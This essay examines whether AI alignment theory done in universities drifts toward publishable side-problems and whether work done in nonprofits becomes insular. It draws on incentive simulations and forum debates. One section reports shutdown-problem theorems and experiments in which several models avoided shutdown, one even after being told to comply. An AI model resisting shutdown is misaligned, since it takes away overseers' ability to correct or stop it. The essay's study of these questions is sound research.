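# Disciplinary Drift and Insularity: The Risks of Doing AI Alignment Theory in Universities and in Nonprofits

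## The two settings and the failure each is accused of

AI alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical study of how to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Theorists mostly produce definitions, theorems, counterexamples and arguments. Most work either in university departments or in nonprofits dedicated to alignment. Critics say that university researchers drift toward problems that journals and conferences will publish but that matter less, and that nonprofit researchers form insular groups with their own vocabulary and results that no outsider has checked. AI companies are a third setting, where commercial interests add different pressures.

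### The shutdown problem

One question in alignment theory is how to build a capable agent that does not resist being switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' corrections, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist them. An agent has such an incentive even without a survival instinct, because it can do more toward almost any goal while it is running. Three of the paper's four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 and the oldest institution dedicated to alignment theory, and the fourth worked at Oxford.

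Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, turned the worry into theorems. The task in Thornley's version is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and that it expects these options to lead to a press with illustrative probabilities of 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. Suppose also that it prefers staying on to shutting down, meaning that it behaves as if it ranked staying on higher. Trying to prevent a press then raises its chance of staying on from 50% to 90%. If the agent has no separate aversion to tampering, and its preferences meet a few consistency conditions, it will try to prevent the press. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause the press.

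An agent with no preference either way would have no such reason to touch the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference. The third theorem shows that agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices early on to control the button later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. Thornley offers the theorems as a guide for designers. Anyone who wants to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone has to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so designers can look for a solution by examining each condition.

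### How researchers in each setting stay in work

Academics need to publish papers to survive in a department, and publication depends on referees' approval. Doctoral students need publications to find posts, and their supervisors need them for promotion and to attract grants and more students. Hiring committees also rely on referees' judgments. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's observation that even professors in a candidate's own field often count refereed publications instead of assessing the work themselves.

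Current university groups include the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, under Vincent Conitzer, and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, under Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Their work tends to take the form usual in the researchers' home discipline. For example, in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, model the tension between making AI helpful and making it harmless as a game between an attacker, a defender and an AI that gives public advice. They prove that giving advice to help the defender involves a fundamental tradeoff when the attacker can read it too.

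In peer review, an editor or conference chair sends a manuscript to a few other specialists, who usually work unpaid and recommend whether to accept it. One example of the standard is a journal's checklist for theory papers, which appears in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025). Authors must confirm that they state assumptions and claims formally, that a reader at the level of a doctoral candidate could verify the proofs, that they explain complex formalism and avoid needless mathematics, and that they cite the tools they use. None of the six items covers whether the theorem would help with the problem that prompted it, though referees can still raise the matter.

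Review is also slow. The head of one safety nonprofit told Celia Ford, for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Machine learning researchers in every setting therefore post preprints, manuscripts on a public server that referees have not yet assessed.

A post at a nonprofit lasts as long as donors pay for it, and colleagues who share the mission judge the work from day to day. Two current examples are the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, and Resolution, which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Timaeus launched in 2026. A funding decision can involve only a few people. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving was its sole funder at the start and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first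 conversation, committing $108 million outright and $52 million more on conditions about hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is also the main funder of Transformer, according to the disclosure in Ford's article.

Nonprofit theorists publish papers too, but much of their work appears first on the Alignment Forum and its parent site LessWrong, which share a database and a staff. The Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* sets out the rules. Members, who numbered 50 to 100 when the staff wrote the page in 2021, can post without any prior check and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Non-members can submit work and wait for a decision. Readers then vote on posts but, unlike referees, have no duty to read the proofs. The page calls this distributed rating "peer review", in its own quotation marks.

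People usually become members of the Alignment Forum only after several existing members are excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In a LessWrong thread titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a moderator wrote that the staff were very unlikely to accept almost any application.

People move between the settings and sometimes work in two at once. Daniel Murfet left a tenured mathematics post for Timaeus and then helped found Resolution, while Benjamin Van Roy is a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. Both are editors of the new Alignment Journal. The charges are therefore best read as claims about working conditions, and a group can avoid the failure typical of its own setting or have the one typical of the other.

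### Drift and insularity

Disciplinary drift occurs when a group gradually replaces the problem it set out to solve with a nearby one that its discipline rewards more. For example, a department might start with the shutdown problem, find that referees like theorems about incomplete preferences, and five years later publish only on incomplete preferences, with a sentence about off-switches at the top of each paper. This would not be drift if the department could still explain how the newer theorems bear on switching an agent off, or if it had openly dropped the old problem for a stated reason.

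Narrowing a problem is a normal part of solving it, and it is not drift when researchers declare and defend it. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues conceived it, also required an agent to repair a broken button, to let people modify its design, and to keep doing so as it changed itself or built new agents. Thornley drops these requirements, says so in a footnote, and in exchange proves results about a wider class of agents. Deliberate simplification can even be the research method. In 2015 Soares described MIRI's research as guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler" (quoted in Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, 2026). Working on a simplified problem becomes drift only when researchers no longer know how to get from it back to the full one.

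A group is insular when it depends on its own members for readers, critics, terms and standards, and so fails to notice its errors or that it has rediscovered known results. A group with close friendships and odd jargon is not insular if competent outsiders read its work and it corrects the mistakes they find. A short period of private work is not insularity either, and mathematicians often keep a half-finished proof to themselves for months. Private work becomes a problem when the group builds on the result, or raises money on it, and outsiders never get to read it.

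Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) gives the standard account of two kinds of insular group. In an epistemic bubble, members do not hear relevant outside voices, often by accident, because people follow their friends and friends resemble one another. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. They give insiders too much credit, dismiss outsiders as dishonest or incompetent, and must share core beliefs that justify this gap in trust. Exposure to a missing argument can burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber because members already have an explanation for why outsiders disagree.

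Records of who reads, cites and meets whom can reveal a bubble, but to find an echo chamber, an observer has to watch whether members answer a competent objection or discount the person who made it. Healthy groups also trust insiders more, so the observer must then judge whether the outsiders have earned the distrust, which is damaging when they have not. Geologists, for example, rightly trust each other more on the age of rocks than they trust young-earth creationists.

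Nguyen also describes how agreement inside a bubble can mislead. Someone who trusts certain peers because they share a belief in a diet learns very little from their agreement about it. The Alignment Forum's way of choosing members would create this problem if members were excited mainly by work they already agreed with, rather than by good work in general, and the rule alone does not show which is the case. Nguyen accepts that agreement that is not independent still carries weight when people had good reasons for choosing whom to trust.

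### Correct, new, relevant

Anyone judging a piece of alignment theory can ask whether it is correct, whether it is new, and whether it is relevant. Relevant work would, if correct, help with the alignment problem that motivated it. A piece can meet some of these criteria and not others, and disciplinary drift affects different criteria than insularity does.

| Question | What an answer takes | Under drift | Under insularity |
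|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Someone able to check the proof or argument | Usually yes; referees check | Errors go unnoticed |
| Is it new? | Knowledge of neighboring fields | Usually yes; referees check | Rediscoveries go unnoticed |
| Is it relevant? | An argument from the result back to the original problem | The argument is weak or missing | Sometimes doubtful, if nobody questions shared assumptions |

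The shutdown theorems show how much the answers can differ. Few people dispute that the theorems are correct. On novelty, Thornley claims greater generality than Soares and colleagues, as does Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, using a different mathematical framework. The main dispute is about relevance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions what Thornley's proof implies about catastrophe, without contesting the proof itself. In Thornley's setting, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. Once someone does, the request is itself evidence that carrying on could end very badly, and an agent with any concern for such outcomes may then prefer to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something foul but drops it when told to. A defender of the catastrophic conclusion must add that powerful agents will be badly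 mistaken about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even after an emphatic warning. Thornley argues that it is hard to make agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of that without being willing to cause a catastrophe.

Thorstad raises the same kind of objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They show that if an agent gives enough weight to the future, any reward function that favors shutdown in a certain unfamiliar situation can be turned into one that favors staying on by swapping two of its values. If training is equally likely to instill any reward function that fits the training data, then agents in such situations will probably avoid shutdown. The mathematics holds, but Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because current models clearly generalize from familiar situations to new ones.

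Experiments on today's systems do not settle this argument. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the figure to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. A reader alarmed by the theorems can point to Grok 4, while a skeptic can answer that the effect vanished with clearer instructions and that nothing serious was at stake in the task. Both can accept all the results because neither set of experiments involved an agent able to cause a catastrophe.

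This is why theory is exposed to both failures. Laypeople can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash, and particle physicists because nuclear engineers rely on their results and reactors work. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field that has no such test and no link to a field that has one. People can judge experts in such a field only by using their own expertise, so someone with a flawed view tends to choose advisers who share the flaw, even without laziness or bad faith. Alignment theory is not an island on correctness, because any competent mathematician can check a proof, but it comes close to being one on relevance. The systems in question do not exist yet, so there is no visible breakdown from which a department could learn that its problem has drifted, or a nonprofit that its shared assumptions are wrong.

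Some theorists say much of this themselves. The founders of Resolution call their own future theories and proofs "toy", and write that an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof. They also think that AI models, despite recent progress in mathematics, still lack the best human researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove. If they are right, automation will make correctness easy to check well before it makes relevance easy to check. The Alignment Research Center rejects any alignment method if its researchers can imagine a plausible way for it to fail, and concedes that this may rule out methods that would work on realistic systems.

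Theorists can still choose problems that show sooner whether their approach works. ARC is looking for explanations of how neural networks produce their behavior that are good enough to predict what a network will do in new situations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the project is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Outsiders would learn from such a failure that the explanations are too hard to find, but if the project succeeded, they would still have to rely on Christiano's argument that the same methods would carry over to systems far more capable than today's.

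## Why each setting is expected to go wrong: the incentives and the models

Theorists get little feedback from the world on whether their work is relevant, so the people who hire, fund and read them strongly influence what they work on. University research is expected to drift because of what those people reward, while nonprofits are expected to become insular because few of those people come from outside the group.

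### The argument for drift

The argument has four steps:

1. A university researcher's career depends on accepted papers.
2. Referees accept papers that fit their field's literature, vocabulary and measures of success.
3. The central problems of alignment fit these badly.
4. University researchers therefore gradually replace the central problems with nearby ones that fit better.

There is good evidence from other fields that publication counts matter for careers. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures for evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, France's national research organization. Junior researchers hired there in 2005 had published an average of 12.5 papers, compared with 22 for those hired in 2013.

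Referees in different disciplines look for different things. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 LessWrong post, wrote that it is hard to publish in a serious AI venue without showing that something works or using theory to explain a known phenomenon. A definition of good behavior for a machine that nobody has built does neither. But philosophers and economists routinely publish theorems about idealized agents, so a philosophy department may reward work on the shutdown problem that a computer science department would not.

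Grant panels can add to the pressure. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically rank proposals by a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. For example, a proposal with scores of 9 and 4 would lose to one with two 7s, even if the reviewer who gave the 9 was right.

The claim that the central problems fit academic publishing badly is the easiest step to dispute, because people disagree about which problems are central. The LessWrong commenter could not imagine publishing enough in the usual venues to make a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a critic doubts Paul Christiano's mathematical research because nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind current AI, has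 come from experiments. If that critic is right, a department that gave up theorems for experiments on current models would be moving toward the central problem, and AI conferences would reward it. Anyone who accuses a group of drift therefore has to say which problem the group set out to solve and why the new one is a poor substitute.

Research can move toward nearby problems in three ways. The first is choice, as when a researcher who cares about the shutdown problem works on something else because it will be ready for the next conference deadline. The second is rewording, where the research stays the same and only its description changes. In a debate under *The role of academia in AI Safety* (2022), a post by PabloAMC on the Effective Altruism Forum, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes suspected that universities would happily take money for a professorship in the safety of artificial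 general intelligence (AGI), spend it on whatever their professors were already doing, and work the words "AGI safety" into press releases and CVs. The third is selection, which can shift a field without any individual changing. People who work on the central problem publish less and fail to get posts, which go to people who never worked on it.

Each route needs a different remedy. Persuading professors that a problem matters can change their choices, but selection will continue as long as committees count papers. A funder worried about rewording can pay for a particular project instead of a professorship. As Byrnes pointed out, the funder can judge a project on its merits.

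### Whether publishing sharpens a problem or waters it down

PabloAMC had started the debate on March 28, 2022, by arguing that AI safety should become a respected academic field. He or she conceded that universities are slow and bureaucratic and that peer review is often poor, but argued mainly that publishing forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. PabloAMC feared that the field would build "castles in the air" without that discipline.

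Simon Skade replied with the drift argument that academics have to publish, so they concentrate on what they can do with current systems and avoid longer and less certain work. They also "goodhart" on quick subproblems, pursuing a measure of success so hard that it stops tracking the goal. Skade added that universities might solve alignment in 100 years when the world needs a solution in 10. PabloAMC thought the criticism was exaggerated and answered that a little goodharting would be better than the current state of the field, in which nobody could measure much progress.

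Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can state a smaller problem whose solution would still help with the full one. Lukas Gloor warned that solving watered-down problems would only mislead people into thinking alignment was easier than it is. PabloAMC replied that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, but agreed that the challenge was knowing where to stop simplifying. According to a later comment in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, someone who can usefully simplify a problem in a field without settled methods may already have solved the hardest part. If so, universities could do a great deal once good subproblems existed but would be badly placed to find them.

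Jaime Sevilla proposed this kind of division of labor, in which the alignment community would write research agendas, problem statements and benchmarks, and academics would solve the problems. Sevilla's model was ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that led to AlexNet, the neural network that won it in 2012. Byrnes doubted that academics were better even at well-defined problems. Byrnes argued that researchers had known for at least two years what they wanted from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, yet Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. Sevilla replied that SHAP and LIME, two important methods in the broader field of interpretability, came from universities.

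Byrnes himself thought there was no general answer. Some projects and people suit a university, and others suit it terribly. Someone who already has a faculty post is well placed to work on alignment there, while someone without the right credentials is not. Byrnes, who disclosed a conflict of interest, proposed deciding case by case whether a project belongs in a university, a company, a nonprofit or independent research, and PabloAMC agreed.

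This reply weakens the drift argument but doesn't refute it. The argument is strongest for a doctoral student who needs several papers in a few years and is working on a problem that may yield nothing in that time. It is much weaker for a tenured professor, or for anyone whose central problem suits a journal. Sevilla expected doctoral students to get better mentoring in universities than in nonprofits, but also to work mostly on irrelevant problems while there. The thread's participants were trading examples and intuitions, so it is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how often drift happens.

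### What selection does over several rounds

An invented example shows how strong selection can be even if nobody changes their mind. Half of a field's researchers work on a central problem and publish one paper each per period, while the other half work on a nearby problem and publish three each. At the end of each period, new researchers fill every post in proportion to the papers published on each problem, and they keep working on the problem they trained on.

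With 100 researchers, the first period yields 50 papers on the central problem and 150 on the nearby one, so the central problem gets 25% of the next generation. Those 25 researchers then publish 25 papers while the other 75 publish 225, so the central problem gets 10% of the generation after that. In general, if researchers on the nearby problem publish *k* times as many papers, the central share after *n* rounds is 1/(1 + *k*ⁿ). The last column of the table shows what happens if a funder reserves a fifth of all posts for the central problem and the rest are still allocated by paper count.

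| Round | Share on the central problem, all hiring by papers | Share with a fifth of posts reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 32% |

Reserving a fifth of the posts stops the collapse, and the share settles at 30%. Other changes to the assumptions matter just as much. If committees gave a paper on the central problem three times the weight, the share would stay at 50%. If researchers on the nearby problem published only 1.2 papers for every one on the central problem, the share would still be 37% after three rounds. The result also depends on students staying with their supervisors' problem and on nobody bringing the central problem in from outside. A round is a complete turnover of posts, which can take decades among professors but only a few years among doctoral students and postdocs. Because alignment theory is so young, selection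 among professors has had little time to act, and choice and rewording could have a larger effect.

Smaldino and McElreath built a fuller model of this kind to explain why weak research methods persist in science. They simulated 100 labs, none of which cheats. Each lab has a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100, and labs that take less care finish their studies sooner. A lab's chance of starting a new study in each time step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. Labs can publish a new finding only if it is positive. After each step, the model replaces one of the older labs with a near-copy of a lab that has earned a lot of credit from publishing, much as successful professors place their students.

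Careless labs also get more false positives. If a lab detects a true effect with probability *W*, it reports a false one with probability *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). With *W* at 0.8 and effort *e* at its starting level of 75, that is 5%. At the minimum effort of 1, it is 67%. In the model, one new hypothesis in ten is true, so these formulas imply that a lab at minimum effort publishes almost nine times as many new findings as one at the starting level, and that about 88% of its findings are false, compared with 36%. In the simulations, effort kept falling until it reached the minimum. This happened even when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the payoff from the original finding, because some careless labs always escaped detection and became the most successful.

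The model does not apply directly to alignment theory. It concerns careless experiments, whereas a referee can check a proof in alignment theory, and the labs in it do not choose between important and unimportant problems. Smaldino and McElreath do mention drift in their discussion, warning that researchers who want to pursue complex questions may end up without jobs if shallower work produces more publications. They think their main result holds as long as negative results are harder to publish or lower effort raises output. The equivalent condition for drift is that easier problems yield more papers per year and committees do not correct for this.

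*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) uses a later version of the model to test something closer to drift, and the result is more mixed. Some labs take on safe projects, which succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit. The others take on risky projects, which succeed less often but earn between 2 and 20 units. Between a quarter and a half of the risk-taking labs can never succeed.

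Selection favored risk more than average earnings would suggest. When a risky success earned 10 units, the average risk-taking lab could expect 0.5 units per round and a safe lab 0.8, yet each kind took over the field equally often. Most risk-taking labs did badly, but the few that did very well earned more than any safe lab, and those were the labs that placed students. Stronger competition for posts helped risk-takers further, because only the very top labs then placed students.

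Risk-takers lost this advantage when their students had to start again with a new project and new odds. Under that condition, safe labs tended to take over in runs where a risky success earned 7 units. Risk-takers did better the more often students inherited their supervisor's chance of success. O'Connor gives the example that a student of someone who models household bargaining can do the same kind of work, while a student of Einstein may not be able to repeat his successes.

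O'Connor also shows that researchers' choices and selection can work against each other. When competition is fierce, each researcher may choose to play safe, while hiring rewards the few who took risks. The model leaves out how little time young researchers have to publish before they look for a job, a pressure that would favor safe projects.

The invented example is too simple for alignment theory because it gives everyone working on the central problem the same modest output. If most of them published nothing and a few had a celebrated result, work on the problem could continue through those few and their students. That is more likely when the result is a proof technique, which students can apply again, than when it is a single insight into how to frame a problem. The discipline would also have to give the result a lot of credit, and O'Connor warns that credit and scientific importance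 do not always go together.

### The argument for insularity

The corresponding argument about nonprofits also has four steps:

1. Members share funders, friends and readers.
2. Newcomers get in when people already inside trust them.
3. Members develop private terms, which make it costly for outsiders to criticize their work.
4. Errors and rediscoveries therefore go unnoticed.

Shared funders and friends make criticism awkward even among honest people. A theorist who finds a serious mistake may have to tell a friend about it, and might damage an organization they both depend on. Academics have friends and patrons too, but a journal editor can send a paper to a reviewer who shares neither with the author. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* described the existing safety scene as informal and intense, with little social distance, and thought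 it would have to make room for a more professional style if it wanted academics to join.

The 2022 debate also addressed entry by trust. PabloAMC doubted that the community had any method for spotting good researchers and suggested that universities could help. Gloor replied that the best judges were people already doing work that the alignment community valued, and that their interviews and work tests did an acceptable job. If people who had specialized in alignment for years were too confused to recognize talent, Gloor argued, academics would be even more confused. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that universities would choose better, but the worry about insularity remains because, as in Nguyen's cognitive islands, the same people still decide which work is valuable and who is fit to judge it.

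Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework, is an example of how private terms can keep outsiders away. It extends Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of how to act on probabilities, and its developers introduced it on the Alignment Forum. *Infrabayesianism* (Rogers, 2022), a post on a discussion board for category theorists, said that AI safety had a few very advanced frameworks that only a small number of people could follow. The post passed on a job advertisement from a program that wanted to fix this with teaching materials such as a textbook and exercises. The advertisement is evidence that the barrier existed and that people inside the field were trying to lower it.

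Suppose a framework takes a month to learn, and a proof that uses it then takes two days to check. A colleague who already knows the framework needs only the two days, but an outside mathematician needs over a month and may get no publication out of it. The outsiders most likely to make the effort are those who already expect the framework to be valuable, so the people who become qualified to criticize it are disproportionately sympathetic to it.

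New ideas often need new words, but the only people who have learned a nonprofit's framework may be its developers and a few admirers. Thousands of people around the world already know algebraic geometry, even though it takes far longer than a month to learn, and many of them have no stake in any particular new result.

The same LessWrong discussion contains a possible example of an epistemic bubble. According to one commenter, the University of York and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had long-running programs on making autonomous systems safe, while people in the effective altruism movement were mostly unaware of such research or uninterested in it. Their lack of interest may have been justified, since the programs mainly concerned more immediate and ordinary hazards, but they would have had to read the work to know that.

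Another participant predicted that academic safety research would have flaws that a reader of the Sequences, LessWrong's founding essays, would quickly notice and most academics might not. A group whose members generally believed this would have the lopsided trust that Nguyen finds in echo chambers. But the same person thought that a tiny fraction of academic work, perhaps 0.05%, could turn out to be critical, and wanted better ways of finding it, which someone in a true echo chamber would have little reason to want.

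In the 2022 debate, one participant also made a positive case for small groups, arguing that progress in a field without settled methods often comes from a single person or "a tight-knit group with high-bandwidth internal communication", rather than from many people working through a list of simplified problems. Sevilla agreed that the community's best work came from a few exceptional people, but expected an attempt to scale it up to end in crackpottery. Sevilla thought universities could make progress even with many mediocre people.

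### What close ties do to a group's conclusions

Philosophers have used computer simulations to study whether close communication helps a group find the truth. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) starts with an example in which it doesn't help. Four medical researchers must choose between a well-understood treatment and a new one that is actually better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment that seems more promising, so only the two who favor the new one test it.

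Suppose that both of them get a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. All four hear both results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Since everyone now thinks the new treatment is probably worse, nobody tests it again. If it is in fact better, the group never discovers its mistake, and the chance of this in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have been 0.56, and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

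Zollman then simulated groups with different patterns of communication, running each 10,000 times. In a "cycle", researchers sit in a ring and hear only from their two neighbors. In a "complete" network, everyone hears from everyone. When complete networks reached the correct answer, they did so much faster than cycles, but they settled on the wrong one more often. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people. Groups were more reliable when they had fewer connections, and when a person's contacts were less connected to each other. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results misleads only a few people, and the others keep testing.

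A nonprofit whose members all read each other's drafts looks a lot like a complete network. But the advantage of sparse networks is less general than Zollman thought. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran his simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had made the better option succeed 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%, so the two were extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the sparse network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%.

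Larger groups benefited less from sparse communication and lost more time to it. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when a problem is hard because there are few researchers, little data or very similar options. In easier cases, it only slows researchers down.

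Alignment theory seems to meet these conditions. Its groups are small, have almost no data on the systems they care about, and find it hard to tell which research program is more promising. But the models support only a cautious conclusion. Rosenstock and colleagues stress that such simple models match real communities only loosely, and they point to a related model in which well-connected groups do better because their members sometimes explore options that look worse. Researchers in these simulations also share experimental results, which can be misleading by chance without anyone being able to tell right away, while alignment theorists mostly share arguments, which others can check immediately.

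In the models, close ties within a nonprofit make hasty agreement there more likely, but its distance from universities makes the whole field less likely to abandon a better option. Zollman's example can be extended to two groups of four, each with the same starting beliefs as before. If all eight people share everything, four of them test the new, better treatment, and the whole field abandons it in the first round if at least three get discouraging results. The chance of that is about 18%. If each group shares results only among its own members, each still has a 16% chance of giving up, but the chance that both do is 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.6%.

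That benefit depends on two conditions. The groups must reach their conclusions independently, which is doubtful if they rely on the same funder or trained under the same people. The group that keeps the better option must also eventually explain it to the other in terms the other can follow. If nobody outside a nonprofit can read its proofs, its separate line of work continues but does not help the rest of the field. Translation therefore matters even if nonprofits are right to keep their distance at first.

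Distrust can slow that exchange. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports simulations in which researchers who discount their neighbors' evidence take longer to reach the truth. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a survey of the literature, describes three quite different models that produce polarization in a similar way, with people forming communities that have high internal trust and low trust toward other communities. Zollman also finds that variety consistently helps with difficult problems, in both models and laboratory experiments, but warns that some ways of preserving it slow agreement and can polarize a community.

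A research community can keep a variety of approaches without cutting its members off from each other. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that researchers be more stubborn or exploratory and keep investigating options that look worse, or that the community demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. A nonprofit could follow this advice by paying one or two members to pursue an approach their colleagues have given up on. A university department gets some of the same benefit from tenure, which lets a stubborn professor continue.

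### Whether each risk belongs to its setting

Both arguments apply to universities and nonprofits alike. Disciplines can be insular too. *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, an article in Nautilus, suggests that the life sciences may be conservative partly because many researchers are suspicious of theory and mathematical models. Theory has a very low profile there, even though the field's biggest idea, evolution by natural selection, began as a theory. A biologist who dismisses an argument because it is mathematical is relying on the discipline's own standards, much as a nonprofit theorist does by ignoring university research. Peer review does not help much here, since the referees come from the same discipline.

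John Wentworth (2024) makes the case for drift outside universities in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post of December 26. He accuses most of the field of working on problems because they are easy, and compares these researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection by funders. In the post's example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, join a training program or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to another kind of work. Bob works on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue with each other. He produces small but tangible results, feels he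 is making progress, and keeps his funding. Funders can easily see that Bob has made progress on something, but not whether it matters for human survival.

This is the drift argument with "tangible output" in place of "accepted paper", and it applies even outside universities, wherever funders can judge the quantity of research more easily than its relevance. A newcomer on a three-month grant may face even more pressure to produce something quickly than a doctoral student does, while a nonprofit with a large grant already committed, like Resolution, has room for slow work. Wentworth applies the same logic to companies, where an executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly has a reason to adopt whichever theory of safety best permits it.

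Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, which corresponds to choice. A third researcher, Carol, briefly sees the core of a hard problem, has no idea where to begin, and turns back to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, such as that the easier version will still be useful, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she does not think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Insularity then makes drift worse, because a close group that shares her assumptions will not ask how her results bear on the original problem.

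Wentworth assumes that most researchers have made this mistake, refers readers to earlier posts for the arguments, and apologizes for speculating about what goes on in other people's heads. He also acknowledges that, under the selection model, the easy problems may be the right ones. Later reviewers disagreed about the post. One rated it −4, argued that much of the supposed streetlighting was correct prioritization of tractable problems, and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in one of the main training programs. Another rated it +4 and praised the account of flinching from hard problems, but thought that people with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

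Critics of easy work also disagree about what the hard work would be. Wentworth thinks the core problems need people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expects a solution to come from experiments and doubts that elaborate mathematics will provide it. Each side could accuse the other's favorite researchers of drift, so a neutral observer cannot accept either accusation without checking it.

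Wentworth's remedy shows how closely the two risks are linked. Wentworth would like any physicists who move into alignment to form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that their colleagues would reward progress on hard problems. The model for this is ILIAD, a 2024 conference in Berkeley on mathematical approaches to alignment. According to *Announcing ILIAD*, the organizers planned for more than 100 participants, and Wentworth was a speaker and led a session track. The program drew on established mathematics from outside alignment, including computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield pioneered, and Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning. Such a community could be separate from most alignment researchers and still have competent outside critics.

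It would also need more than one center. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* recalled that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach resembling agent foundations, MIRI's study of idealized reasoners, was doomed. The commenter considered its broad goals essential to any serious attempt at alignment. If so, the episode resembles Zollman's example of medical researchers, in which one group's discouraging result turns a whole field away from an option it has not finished testing.

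## What researchers report, and what surveys and publication counts show

Incentive arguments and simulations can show when to expect drift or insularity, but not whether either has happened. Some researchers have described what they saw in universities or nonprofits, and a few have surveyed colleagues or counted papers. Most of them wrote about AI safety as a whole, including experiments and policy work, so their findings apply only partly to theorists.

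### A professor's case for publishing

David Krueger is a machine learning researcher who became a professor at Cambridge and later moved to Montreal. In *AI x-risk reduction*, he explained why he had chosen academia over industry for work on catastrophic risks from AI. He first wrote that his arguments for academia were generally stronger than other people's arguments for industry. He later replaced this with a weaker claim, that people tended to leave conversations about this choice thinking better of academia than before. He added that he was not very confident and had given no evidence.

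On September 3, 2022, after about a year at Cambridge, Krueger posted an update that answers part of the drift argument. He wrote that researchers can bring a topic academics consider out of bounds into academia if they treat it with enough technical rigor. He thought this was worth doing because other machine learning researchers could build on the work, and because people who ignore academic standards find it much harder to tell whether they are making progress.

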